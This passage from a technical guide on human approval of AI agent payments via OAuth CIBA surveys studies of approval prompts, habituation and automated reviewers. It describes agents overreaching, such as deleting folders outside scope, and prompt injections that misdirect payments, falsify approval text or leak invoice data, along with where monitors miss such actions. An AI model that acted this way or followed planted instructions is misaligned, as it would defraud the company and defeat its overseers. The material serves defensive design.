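To sign the opening request, the service puts all the request's parameters into one signed text, together with its own name, the intended server, a unique identifier and the times between which the message is valid. The server can store this text as evidence. If the service later denied having requested approval for the payment, the company could check the signature. Tonge and colleagues give this use in auditing as a reason for requiring signed requests, because a CIBA server has to trust the client more than it would in a browser-based flow.

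The 60-minute limit applies to the signed message, which the server has to receive before it expires, and not to the time the manager has to approve. In the profile's example, the message is valid for 300 seconds, while the client requests a 120-second expiry for the approval. A company could therefore follow the profile and still give the manager eight hours to approve, if its server allows it.

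The ban on push is more a precaution than a response to a known attack. In *CIBA*, the proposal behind the rule, Tonge argued that push differs so much from other OAuth flows that developers are more likely to make mistakes, and that push makes it harder to issue tokens that only the right client can use. CIBA Core describes a way to solve the second problem by binding pushed tokens to a client's key, but each server has to build it.

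To prevent unsolicited prompts, Tonge and colleagues recommend a single-use `login_hint` that the user's own device generates, such as a code that a shopper shows at the till. This fits agents badly because the finance manager is not there to supply the hint when the service needs it. The profile also accepts an `id_token_hint`, which at least shows that the manager has logged in to this service before. An email address, as in the request above, is the weakest choice because anyone can know it.

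The profile also defines an optional `request_context` field for information that helps the server detect fraud. Tonge and colleagues were thinking of a payment terminal's location, but they left the contents undefined. The service could send the date of the bank change in this field, and the server could then require a stronger login.

The FAPI-CIBA profile builds on version 1.0 of the Foundation's financial-grade rules, but the working group strongly recommends version 2.0 for new systems. Postnikov's *Simplifying the usage of FAPI-CIBA and FAPI 2 profiles together* proposes that the group name CIBA as a valid option in version 2.0 and apply the same authentication and signing rules to both. Until the group does so, each company has to work out for itself how to combine the two.

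### When the user starts the approval

CIBA takes its default polling interval of 5 seconds and most of its polling errors from the device authorization grant, which Denniss and colleagues wrote for televisions and printers. A television shows a web address and a short code, then polls for its token while the user opens the address on a phone, logs in, enters the code and approves. In the published example, the user has 1,800 seconds, fifteen times as long as in CIBA's example, because the user has to find a phone and type.

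CIBA differs from the device grant mainly in that the client, rather than the user, contacts the server about the approval. The client can therefore reach a person who is somewhere else and doesn't know about the request, but it has to send a hint identifying that person, who may get an unexpected prompt. For example, an accounts-payable agent on a server has no screen in front of the manager. To use the device grant, the company would have to send the manager a code by email or chat, which would train the manager to enter codes from messages.

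Criminals already exploit that habit. An attacker starts the flow on their own device, sends the victim the code with a plausible story, and receives the token when the victim approves. In the discussion that Postnikov opened, Nicholas Irving favoured a flow with QR codes because it spares users the stream of notifications. Pieter Kasselman replied that attackers had exploited the device grant many times, and that it is in some ways more vulnerable than CIBA. Both have a point, because a CIBA attacker needs access to a registered client, which is harder to get than a code, but can then reach the manager without persuading them to open anything.

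The device grant also doesn't name an approver in advance, whereas a CIBA request names the finance manager. With the device grant, whoever enters the code and logs in gives the answer, so the clerk could approve the 10,000 euro payment unless the company afterwards checked who had logged in.

Kasselman and colleagues, in their guidance on flows that span two devices, treat both protocols as exposed to the same kind of deception because no technical link connects the requesting device with the approving one. They advise designers to require the devices to be close together where possible. A shop can do this because the shopper stands next to the terminal. The agent may run in a data centre in another country, so the company can't use distance as a check and has to rely on the prompt's content and the manager's judgement of it.

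## Tying an approval to the right person, request and action

An approval protects the company only if the finance manager gave it and knew which payment it was for, and the agent then makes that payment with the details shown on the screen. Each condition can fail on its own. The clerk might respond in the manager's place, the manager might mistake one request for another, or the agent might use a genuine approval to make a different payment.

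### The right person

The access request service chooses the approver, and the user hint in the CIBA request passes that choice to the authorization server. If the agent could supply the hint, an attacker could plant an instruction in an invoice telling the agent to name an accomplice as the approver. The service should therefore look up the approver in the company's directory and ignore any name the agent proposes.

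Fernandez and colleagues recommend that the issuer of a `login_hint_token` sign it. Unlike a plain email address, a signed hint lets the server verify who issued it, which makes it harder for a rogue client to inject invented identifiers or collect real ones. If the company's directory signed the hints, an attacker who took over the access request service could not simply send prompts to every employee.

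The server should use an `id_token_hint` only to identify the user, not as a credential. ID tokens are usually short-lived, so Fernandez and colleagues advise servers to accept expired ones as hints for a reasonable period. The server should still check that it issued the token and that the token was meant for this client. Tonge and colleagues add that a `login_hint` or `login_hint_token` should not carry information about what the user is authorizing.

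The hint determines who receives the prompt, but if the manager leaves an unlocked phone on a desk, anyone nearby can tap "approve". The service can use `acr_values` to list the kinds of authentication it wants in order of preference, such as a hardware key first and a fingerprint second. CIBA Core strongly recommends that the server report the level achieved in the ID token's `acr` field, and the financial-grade profile requires this if the server supports the field. The service should treat a missing level as a failure and check that the ID token identifies the chosen manager.

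Auth0 can deliver the approval request as a push notification or as an email with a link. Email is a poor choice if the company's agents read the manager's mail, because an agent might open the link itself. Kasselman and colleagues advise against using CIBA when the request and the approval happen on the same device. An agent that operates the manager's phone could perhaps tap the approve button itself, and the approval would no longer be out of band.

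### A code for two screens

The binding message was designed for someone looking at two screens. In Tonge and colleagues' example, a shopper enters an identifier at a payment terminal, which displays a code. The shopper's phone also shows a code, and the shopper approves only if the two match. In a call centre, an employee could read the code aloud instead.

The code prevents a mix-up that the correct hint and a strong login can't. Suppose a fraudster who knows the shopper's identifier starts another payment at the same moment. Both prompts go to the shopper's phone, and the shopper is expecting one. If the requests look similar, the shopper can tell them apart only by the code. Fernandez and colleagues therefore recommend a fairly short message in plain characters with a random part, and give `W4SCT` as an example.

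The accounts-payable agent has no second screen, so a manager whose phone shows `K7QM` has nothing to compare it with. The message has to describe the request instead. Ping Identity allows messages of up to 100 characters, and its sample begins "Allow ExampleBank to transfer £50 from 'Main' to 'Savings'?" South hopes for more detail, arguing in the whitepaper that binding messages let agents "provide rich context about requested actions" to people who may answer long after the task began.

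That is a lot to expect from a field meant for a short code, but length is the smaller problem. The main facts about the suspicious payment fit into 86 characters (the supplier and account are invented):

```
Pay EUR 10,000 to Northgate Paper, DE89370400440532013000, account changed 3 Dec. K7QM
```

The bigger problem is that the requester writes the description. The manager can check a matching code on the phone against a second display, but has to take the description on trust. If the agent's language model writes it, a prompt injection could make it read "Monthly paper order, new account confirmed by phone". The access request service should instead fill in a fixed template with values from the blocked call and the supplier register.

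The service can also send the details of a request in structured fields, separate from the message. For card payments, Postnikov requires a binding message that states the purpose, plus fields for the amount, currency, card and merchant's name.

A company can also restore the second screen by using the list of open approvals described earlier. The manager opens the list on a laptop, sees `K7QM` beside the payment and clicks "review", and the phone then shows the same code. The match confirms that the prompt belongs to that entry, but not that the entry is accurate, because both screens get their information from the same service.

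### Prompts nobody asked for

Because the client starts the exchange, an attacker may be able to send prompts to people who have requested nothing. Kasselman and colleagues, whose guidance became an IETF Best Current Practice in August 2026, describe several ways to exploit this. For example, an attacker can trigger a transaction for every customer on a list and wait for the few who approve. An attacker can also send repeated requests at night until a sleepy administrator accidentally approves one while trying to stop the notifications.

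In the most elaborate version, a caller claims to work for the victim's bank and warns of fraudulent transactions. The caller then triggers several, which the victim correctly declines. Next, the caller says the money must move to a new account for safety, and the victim approves that transfer.

An attacker targeting an accounts-payable agent may not need access to a CIBA client. They could make the company's own systems send the manager fifty approval prompts by emailing the company fifty invoices that score between the permit and deny thresholds.

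CIBA's built-in defence against unsolicited prompts is the user code, a secret such as a PIN that the user knows and the server can verify. The client has to ask the user for the code before each request, and if it is missing or wrong, the server returns an error and sends nothing to the user's phone. This works at a shop till, where the shopper can type the code, but it suits an unattended agent badly. The CIBA specification (Fernandez et al.) forbids the client to store the code, so a service running overnight would have to wake the manager to get the code before it could send the approval prompt. If the service stored the code anyway, a correct code would no longer show that the manager was expecting the request.

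Fernandez and colleagues suggest waiving the code for clients that have already established a secure session with the user. The list of open approvals can qualify if the manager logs in to it before tapping "review".

Number matching makes it harder for users to skip comparing codes. One screen displays a number, and the user has to type it into the phone before approving. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has recommended it since 2022 for organisations that rely on push prompts and can't yet use phishing-resistant methods. In its 2025 digital identity guidelines, the US standards institute NIST stopped accepting logins in which users only compare two codes and tap "approve", because users may approve without comparing the codes. They may do the same with CIBA's binding message. Kasselman and colleagues describe a similar check in which the phone receives a code and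 the user types it into the requesting device.

An unattended agent can't display a number or a binding message, but the list of open approvals could display the number. The manager would read it on the laptop and type it into the phone. This should stop most accidental approvals, including those by someone half asleep. It won't stop the caller who claims to be from the bank if that caller can see the number and read it out.

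The server can limit how many requests it accepts from one client and how many prompts it sends to one user, and neither limit needs a second screen. In the earlier illustration of repeated prompts, a limit of five an hour would cut the chance of a mistaken approval within eight hours from 91% to 33%. Kasselman and colleagues note that such limits do little against an attacker who sends only a few requests. Fifty fraudulent invoices could also use up the quota while a genuine payment waits. Requests over the limit should therefore go on the list without a prompt, so the manager can still find them.

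The prompt should also make refusal easy. Kasselman and colleagues recommend making "decline" the default or giving it about as much prominence as "approve". They also recommend an on-screen reminder to decline any request the user neither started nor expected. This works for a shopper, but the finance manager starts none of the agent's requests and would have to decline them all. If prompts arrive only after the manager opens an entry on the list, the manager can treat any other prompt as suspicious.

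A fraud-reporting button in the approval app would make such a refusal more useful. After a report, the company could hold every other payment to the same account, and the authorization server could cancel any tokens it had already issued in the attack.

### The right action

Suppose the self-employed designer from the earlier example receives the same invoice, and the designer's agent asks for approval with the scope `payments`. The phone shows 10,000 euros and the supplier's name because the binding message contains them, but that message doesn't limit the resulting token, which permits payments in general. Until the token expires, the agent could use it to send 50,000 euros to someone else, and a payment service that checks only the scope would accept the call.

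Authorization details can close this gap. Lodderstedt and colleagues allow them wherever OAuth uses a scope for the same purpose, including in CIBA requests. For the payment, they could be:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "10000.00" },
    "creditorName": "Northgate Paper",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE89370400440532013000" },
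    "accountChangedOn": "2026-12-03"
  }
]
```

Most of these fields come from Lodderstedt and colleagues' payment example, but `accountChangedOn` is an addition. The authorization server controls which fields each type may contain and which are required, so it can require `accountChangedOn` to prevent a client from leaving out the date that makes the payment suspicious. A dishonest client could still enter a false date, so the value should come from the supplier register.

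The details then pass through the following steps:

1. The client copies the values from the blocked call into the CIBA request. The server rejects the request if it doesn't know the type, or if a field is missing, unknown or invalid.
2. The server presents the details on the phone. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the layout to each deployment. In Auth0's product, the phone app fetches the details from the server and displays them on the consent screen.
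3. The designer approves, and the server returns a token together with the details it has granted. These may differ from the request, for example because the user approved less or chose which account to pay from.
4. The server makes the details available to the payment service, either inside the signed token or in reply to a query about the token.
5. The payment service compares the details with the payment it is about to make, and refuses if they don't match.

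Mistakes at steps 2 and 5 are easy to overlook. Auth0 warns that an app that selects details by type may not display the others, and advises developers to show them all. Auth0 checks only that each object has a permitted type, so the payment service has to validate the amount and account. If that service reads only the scope, the agent gets a general permission even though the designer sees an exact payment on the phone.

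The comparison at step 5 is literal. Lodderstedt and colleagues rule out any normalization of text values, so "10000" doesn't match "10000.00", and an account number with spaces doesn't match the same number without spaces. The client and the payment service need to agree on one format, or the service will refuse genuine payments. That is inconvenient but safer than a loose comparison.

In the company, the finance manager's token is only proof of approval, so the details would have a different type, such as `payment_approval`, which the payment service doesn't accept. The access request service passes the granted details on with the approval, and the decision point compares them with the gateway's query. The agent then pays with its own broad token, so the gateway has to ensure that only the approved payment goes out.

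### One payment, soon, from the right client

Authorization details limit what the agent may pay, but not how often. CIBA's `auth_req_id` works only once, whereas the client can present an ordinary access token repeatedly until it expires. A token that lasts 120 seconds would give the agent time to pay the same invoice twice. The payment service needs to record each approval it has used and refuse to use it again.

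*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) ties approval to action through a permit that covers a single effect. The system rechecks the permit and uses it up when the effect happens, so two simultaneous calls can't both succeed with the same permit. In a test set, the paper's model of the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The sequences were constructed, so they show that the rules work as intended but not how a live payment system would perform.

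A short lifetime limits how long a stolen or misused token remains useful, unless the client also holds a refresh token. Auth0 issues a refresh token only if the client included the `offline_access` scope in its initial request. Auth0 also ignores earlier grants when it handles a CIBA request, so a previous approval can't authorize a new request.

An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. A sender-constrained token works only for a client that can also prove it holds a specific private key. The OpenID Foundation's *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (2025) specifies how clients obtain such tokens for high-value uses. An attacker who copied one from a log file couldn't use it without the key. However, as Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who controls the client can use the key without copying it. Key binding therefore doesn't defend against prompt injection, because the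 misled agent is the rightful holder of both the token and the key. Protection then has to come from tying the approval to the exact amount and account.

Even an exact, single-use approval covers only the payment. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent whose task allows it to spend twenty dollars on an isolated, read-only cloud server. The payment and delivery are in order, but the server comes with an administrator's credential. They argue that the system should check what any newly acquired resource can do before releasing it to the agent.

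### Dynamic linking in European payments

European banks already tie approvals to exact payments. Since September 2019, EU rules on strong customer authentication have required this for remote electronic payments, under the name dynamic linking. Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 sets four conditions:

- The payer sees the amount and the payee.
- The authentication code is specific to that amount and payee.
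- The code that the bank accepts corresponds to the amount and payee the payer agreed to.
- Any change to the amount or the payee invalidates the code.

Lodderstedt and colleagues' sample token shows the link between OAuth and this rule. It contains the exact payment and lists the login level as `psd2_sca`, named after the EU's second payment services directive and its term "strong customer authentication".

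The rule has exemptions, including one for some payment systems reserved for businesses, so it won't cover every payment by a company's agent. It is also looser for batch payments, where the code has to be specific only to the total amount and the listed payees. If a manager approved 30,000 euros for three suppliers, the code alone would not fix how much each supplier receives. An agent that pays in batches needs a separate authorization details object for each payment.

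Dynamic linking shows that exact approvals are practical on a large scale. It would not stop the fraud in the example, though, because the request already contains the criminal's account when the manager sees it, and the code would be linked to that account. Checking the payee's name addresses this more directly. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to tell payers, before they authorize a transfer, whether the payee's name matches the account number. If the gateway could get that result before asking the manager, the approval screen could show it beside the date of the change.

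Google's Agent Payments Protocol applies a similar idea to purchases by agents. As South describes it, the user's approval of a specific purchase produces a signed Cart Mandate, which others can verify later. For tasks authorized in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the purchase precisely meets the conditions of an earlier Intent Mandate. In the terms used for the accounts-payable agent, this advance authorization is a grant, not an approval, so an auditor needs to know whether a Cart Mandate came from a grant or an approval.

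### When the agent changes the payment

Suppose the manager approves 10,000 euros, and the agent then finds a late fee on the invoice and submits 10,400. The change may be legitimate, but nobody has approved the new amount, so the gateway should refuse the call and treat it as a new request, with its own risk score and, if necessary, its own approval prompt.

The gateway can avoid many such changes by holding the original call while the manager decides and releasing it after approval, so the agent can't rewrite the arguments. If the agent has to send the call again, as in the designer's case, the payment service must check every argument that affects the outcome against the approved call. These arguments include the currency and any instant-transfer option, which may make the money harder to recover.

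Holding the call does not guarantee the destination if the call identifies the account by a reference, such as `supplier-417-account-2` in the earlier sample query. If someone changes the account number for that label in the register after the manager approves it, the money will go to a different account even though the call's arguments have not changed. The approval should therefore contain the account number itself, and the payment service should compare it with the number it is about to use.

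The company might accept some changes, such as letting the agent pay 9,800 euros under an approval for 10,000 if the supplier grants a discount. Lodderstedt and colleagues define no general way to decide whether one set of details permits less than another, so the definition of each type has to provide one. A company could treat the amount as a maximum and require an exact match for the account. It would still have to count the approval as used after the first payment, or the agent could send the remaining 200 euros later. Under the stricter European rule, any change to the amount invalidates the code.

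When a call doesn't match its approval, the client needs to know what to request next. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for this, `insufficient_authorization_details`. The payment service can return it with a corrected set of details, which the client can use directly in a new request. This saves developers from inventing their own repair procedure, but it also makes it easy for software to send the manager one prompt after another. The access request service should count these repeats towards the limit on prompts, and the new screen should show the old and new values side by side. Otherwise, a manager who has just approved 10,000 euros to Northgate Paper could mistake a 10,400-euro request for a duplicate and approve it without reading it.

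## How well people judge the requests they are sent

The controls described so far can show an accurate prompt for the 10,000 euro payment on the finance manager's phone and ensure that approval covers only that payment, but they can't stop the fraud if the manager approves it. Two rates measure how well people judge requests. The false approval rate is the share of harmful requests they approve, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests they refuse.

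The false approval rate and the false refusal rate mean little on their own, because a manager can get the first to zero by refusing every request, or the second to zero by approving every request, without judging any of them. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure when harm is rare. In the earlier illustration, 200 of every 201 payments that follow a change of bank details are legitimate, so a manager who approves them all unread is right 99.5% of the time.

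Calculating either rate also requires someone to decide which requests were harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged the riskiness of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Fraud is easy to classify as harmful in hindsight, but it is harder to say whether an agent that reads its user's bank statement to plan a holiday budget has done harm.

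### What the approval screen shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) measured both rates for four approval screens. Twenty volunteers tested each screen, and each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent, six of them malicious. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all legitimate, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem. Similarly, the 10,000 euro payment looks normal to anyone who doesn't know where the account number came from.

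| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | The description and the full tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Chronological log | The full call, the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
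| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, organized around the effect of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With the consequence screen, the false approval rate was less than half the rate with the conventional prompt, but the false refusal rate rose from 8.3% to 14.2% and the median decision took twice as long. The trade-off was worthwhile in this study, where people approved 37 fewer unsafe requests and refused 7 more legitimate ones. That result depends on the study's even split between malicious and legitimate requests, which does not occur in real accounts departments.

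Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The false approval rate was 22.5 points lower with the chronological log than with the conventional prompt. The consequence screen added no facts to the log, so comparing the two isolates the effect of organization. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence screen. After adjusting for the type of task and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Because the interval includes zero, better organization may not have affected decisions. It probably saved a few seconds, although the interval for time saved only just excludes zero.

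The consequence screen quotes the user's original restriction, lists the exact pending action and describes the combined effect in a sentence or two, with links to the supporting events. It does not show whether the action breaks the restriction. For the payment, it might read: "The account number comes from an email received yesterday. This payment would send 10,000 euros to that account." The access request service could show this only if the company recorded where the number came from. A sentence or two may also be too short to explain a long chain of events. When a violation depended on a link between several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

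The payment is harder to judge than these scenarios in one respect. The log and the consequence screen contained every fact a volunteer needed, but no company record shows whether Northgate Paper really changed banks. To find out, the manager has to phone the supplier on a number the company already had. People often miss this kind of step. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw agents at work. They tested the agents' work and looked at the results, but skipped the one check that would have revealed a hidden defect. A manager who carefully compares the invoice with the order but doesn't phone the supplier makes the same mistake. Participants were also about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied a great deal, so the manager's confidence is a poor guide to whether the check was sufficient.

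### Can software supply the evidence?

The volunteers saw consequence statements that were always correct. Hossain and colleagues separately tested, without volunteers, whether a monitor could find the consequences on its own. The monitor records each tool call, tracks which files derive from which, and compares the result with the user's instructions. Of 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed 7 and reported insufficient evidence for 6. Of 120 legitimate actions, it wrongly flagged 5 and reported insufficient evidence for 2.

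Memory mattered as much here as it did for anomaly detection. The monitor caught 86.2% of the violations that were visible only across several steps. It caught 63.8% with incomplete logs and 20.0% without its record of earlier events.

When the monitor blocked actions automatically, unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The tests used small open models and scripted variants of 24 attack templates, so they are better evidence that the method works than of the exact percentages. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the software should block the actions it can determine are unauthorized and send people the cases where it lacks evidence, with a note of what is missing. For the payment, the note would be "nobody has confirmed the new account with the supplier", so the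 manager would also know what to do.

### When an escalation becomes an approval

Even with better approval screens, designers must still decide which requests should reach a person. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements in August with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and the other seven were overreach, which went beyond what the person had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

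- Thirty-four people approved or refused every action.
- Forty-four people worked with an automated review, in which a language model let 8 actions through and sent them the other 10, including all 7 overreach actions.
- Thirty-five people first wrote a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

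People who wrote rules got the weakest protection. Their rules and the decisions that followed them blocked 39.6% of overreach, compared with 59.6% for per-action approval and 53.9% for automated review. After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The difference from automated review was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons.

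The rules failed because participants rarely used them to settle anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They then had to answer the requests during the simulated day, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under these rules. "Allow" rules let through the other 15.

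Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Of the people who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, a call they hadn't requested but may well have wanted. Excluding that call, the group's approval rate for overreach falls from 40.3% to 32.4%.

When prompted about overreach actions, people approved 40.3% of them under per-action approval, 46.1% under automated review and 66.8% under their own rules. Those who wrote rules saw the fewest of these prompts. A participant who had chosen "never" for private information got no prompts about it, so the 66.8% leaves out the most cautious decisions. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that writing rules makes people careless.

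The automated review is the arrangement closest to the October 2025 proposal. The model removed almost half of the prompts without missing any overreach. If fewer prompts were enough to make people judge better, this group should have done better than the people who answered all 18. It did slightly worse, but with groups of this size the difference could easily be due to chance. However, 18 prompts in about eleven minutes may have been too few to tire anyone, and nobody stood to lose real money.

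A company that escalates only some requests depends on the judgment of the person who answers them. That person may approve almost half of the requests the company would rather refuse, or more. If the company knows that it would always refuse a certain kind of request, it should set its policy for those requests to "never" rather than "ask".

### Permissions with a narrower scope

A company can also reduce prompts by letting an approval cover future requests of the same kind. The usual "always allow" button is too broad because it covers everything the tool can do. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) built a consent tool that offers narrower choices, such as letting an agent search one folder but not the whole disk. If a later call goes outside that scope, the consent tool prompts the user again.

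In a study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions when its scope was limited and in 13.3% when it covered the whole tool. The scoped permissions then let 41.9% of calls proceed without a prompt. A similar permission for payments would be "always allow invoices from Northgate Paper to this account number". Next month's invoice would be paid without a prompt, but the person would be asked again if an invoice had a new account number.

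These results show which permissions people prefer, but they provide little evidence of whether people recognize a harmful request. Before the study began, 3 of the 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of the prompts.

### How habituation shows up

Habituation, in which people stop examining a prompt because it has become familiar, is one cause of the consent fatigue described earlier. Developers of coding agents have the most data on it because their products prompt users for approval so often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this is not a false approval rate. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they don't agree to everything. But rejecting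 a plan often just means asking for changes, so comparing the two figures doesn't reliably show whether users pay more attention to plans.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, so the false approval rate was 86.4%. Early in a session about 17% refused, but after 50 or more prompts only about 5% did.

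The testers had less reason to be careful than a finance manager, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing these prompts. The decline during sessions may partly reflect that people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later responses. Even so, the false approval rate of 86.4% would have to fall a long way after correcting for these factors before human review looked reliable.

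*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) contains evidence from ordinary work over a longer period. Reviewers' approval rate for code written by agents rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their reviews. The increase tracked each reviewer's experience rather than calendar time, and the code changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, they may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, and the study does not distinguish justified approvals from careless ones.

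In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said that they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Self-reports like these probably understate how carelessly people review requests.

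Even a careful user can approve a harmful action if the prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents that had damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not contain enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine however closely the user reads it, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. The reports cover only failures and known flaws, so they can't show how often review works.

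### Automated review compared with people

Anthropic also ran the testers' dangerous commands through its auto mode, a language model that checks an agent's actions before they run. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved. It allowed 116 commands, and testers blocked only 6 of those, or about 5%. They blocked about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked. Having a hurried person check the commands that auto mode allowed would have caught very little, because people did worst on the commands it missed.

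Other figures come from developers' tests of their own products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation in which the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees' agents but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's tests of a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's protected environment. It caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections. The agent stopped to ask a person about 200 times less often than before.

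| Source | Who judged, and what | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers with a conventional prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Volunteers with the consequence screen | 24.2% | 14.2% |
| Yan | People who approved every action | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| Anthropic | Paid testers, one dangerous command each | 86.4% | No figure |
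| Anthropic | Auto mode, the same commands | 11.0% | No figure |
| Anthropic | Auto mode, employees' real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review, artificial overreach and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |

Only the two rows for the testers' commands compare people and software on the same task. The other rows differ in what counted as harmful and how obvious the harm was. The 0.9% for Auto-review also depends on the assumption that users were right whenever they approved an action, which the testers' results make doubtful.

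A different definition of harm can reverse the result. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions through auto mode, which caught 6 of the 291 times an agent went outside the scope the user had approved. Their own tool caught 278. In one session, an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed this as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues explain that auto mode judges whether an action is dangerous in itself and has no record of what the user approved earlier. They defined scope violations in the terms their own tool uses, so part of its advantage comes from the definition, but an action can clearly be safe in itself and still exceed what the user approved.

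Because of this gap, a reviewer like auto mode would probably let the suspicious payment through. When Anthropic examined the actions that auto mode had missed, it found that the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. "Pay this month's invoices" could easily look like consent to the payment. Auto mode also reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the results that tools return. This prevents a planted email from influencing it, but it would also hide the date in the supplier register. A simple rule that reads the register would hold the payment.

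Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. The test results come from people who were busy with something else, so they are consistent with this advice if the reviewer is careful and has time. A finance manager with one unusual payment to check could be careful and unhurried, or could be as busy as the testers.

### Fewer prompts, but rare harm

The case for risk-based escalation rests mainly on reducing the number of prompts, though it also changes the share of them that are harmful. If people refuse 17% of dangerous commands when they are fresh and 5% after dozens of prompts, a system that prompts them less often should get better decisions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% said that they look harder at an unexpected request, and 76.6% at one that would write, delete or gain extra privileges. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models a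 reviewer's attention as limited, with every escalation using up some of it. In that model, sending a person more actions can make the outcome worse, because routine requests leave less attention for dangerous ones. The model assumes that reviewers tire, so it can't count as independent evidence that they do.

People may approve requests carelessly because harm is rare even among escalated requests. If about one in 200 escalated payments is fraudulent, as in the earlier illustration, a manager who gets ten prompts a month will see a fraud about once every 20 months. Every approval in between will turn out fine, so the manager will have good reason to expect the next one to be fine too.

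Some evidence suggests that people catch fewer harmful requests when those requests are rare. Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who saw six malicious requests in twelve, stopped 45% of the malicious ones even with the least informative screen. The tasks and the people also differed, so rarity may explain only part of the gap. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and call for studies that vary how often violations occur. People can also judge poorly when harmful requests are common. In Yan's automated review, 7 of the 10 prompts were overreach, and people approved 46.1% of those.

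Both arguments can be right. Cutting hundreds of prompts a day to a few a week should prevent the fatigue that builds up within a session, but it won't make the manager suspicious of a type of request that has always been legitimate before. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the number of prompts and the share of harmful ones independently, which none of these studies did.

None of these studies used CIBA prompts on a phone with a live risk score, and no later study appears to have done so. Until recently, researchers had few such products to study. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked people for approval while the agent was running, but as of April none adjusted its prompts to the risk of the request. A phone could make people more careful, because the prompt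 interrupts them and requires a fingerprint, or less careful, because the screen is small and they are doing something else. People in these studies approved 24% to 86% of harmful requests. A company therefore can't use that range to estimate how its own approvers will perform, but the range is a reason to test them.

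## Where to set the thresholds

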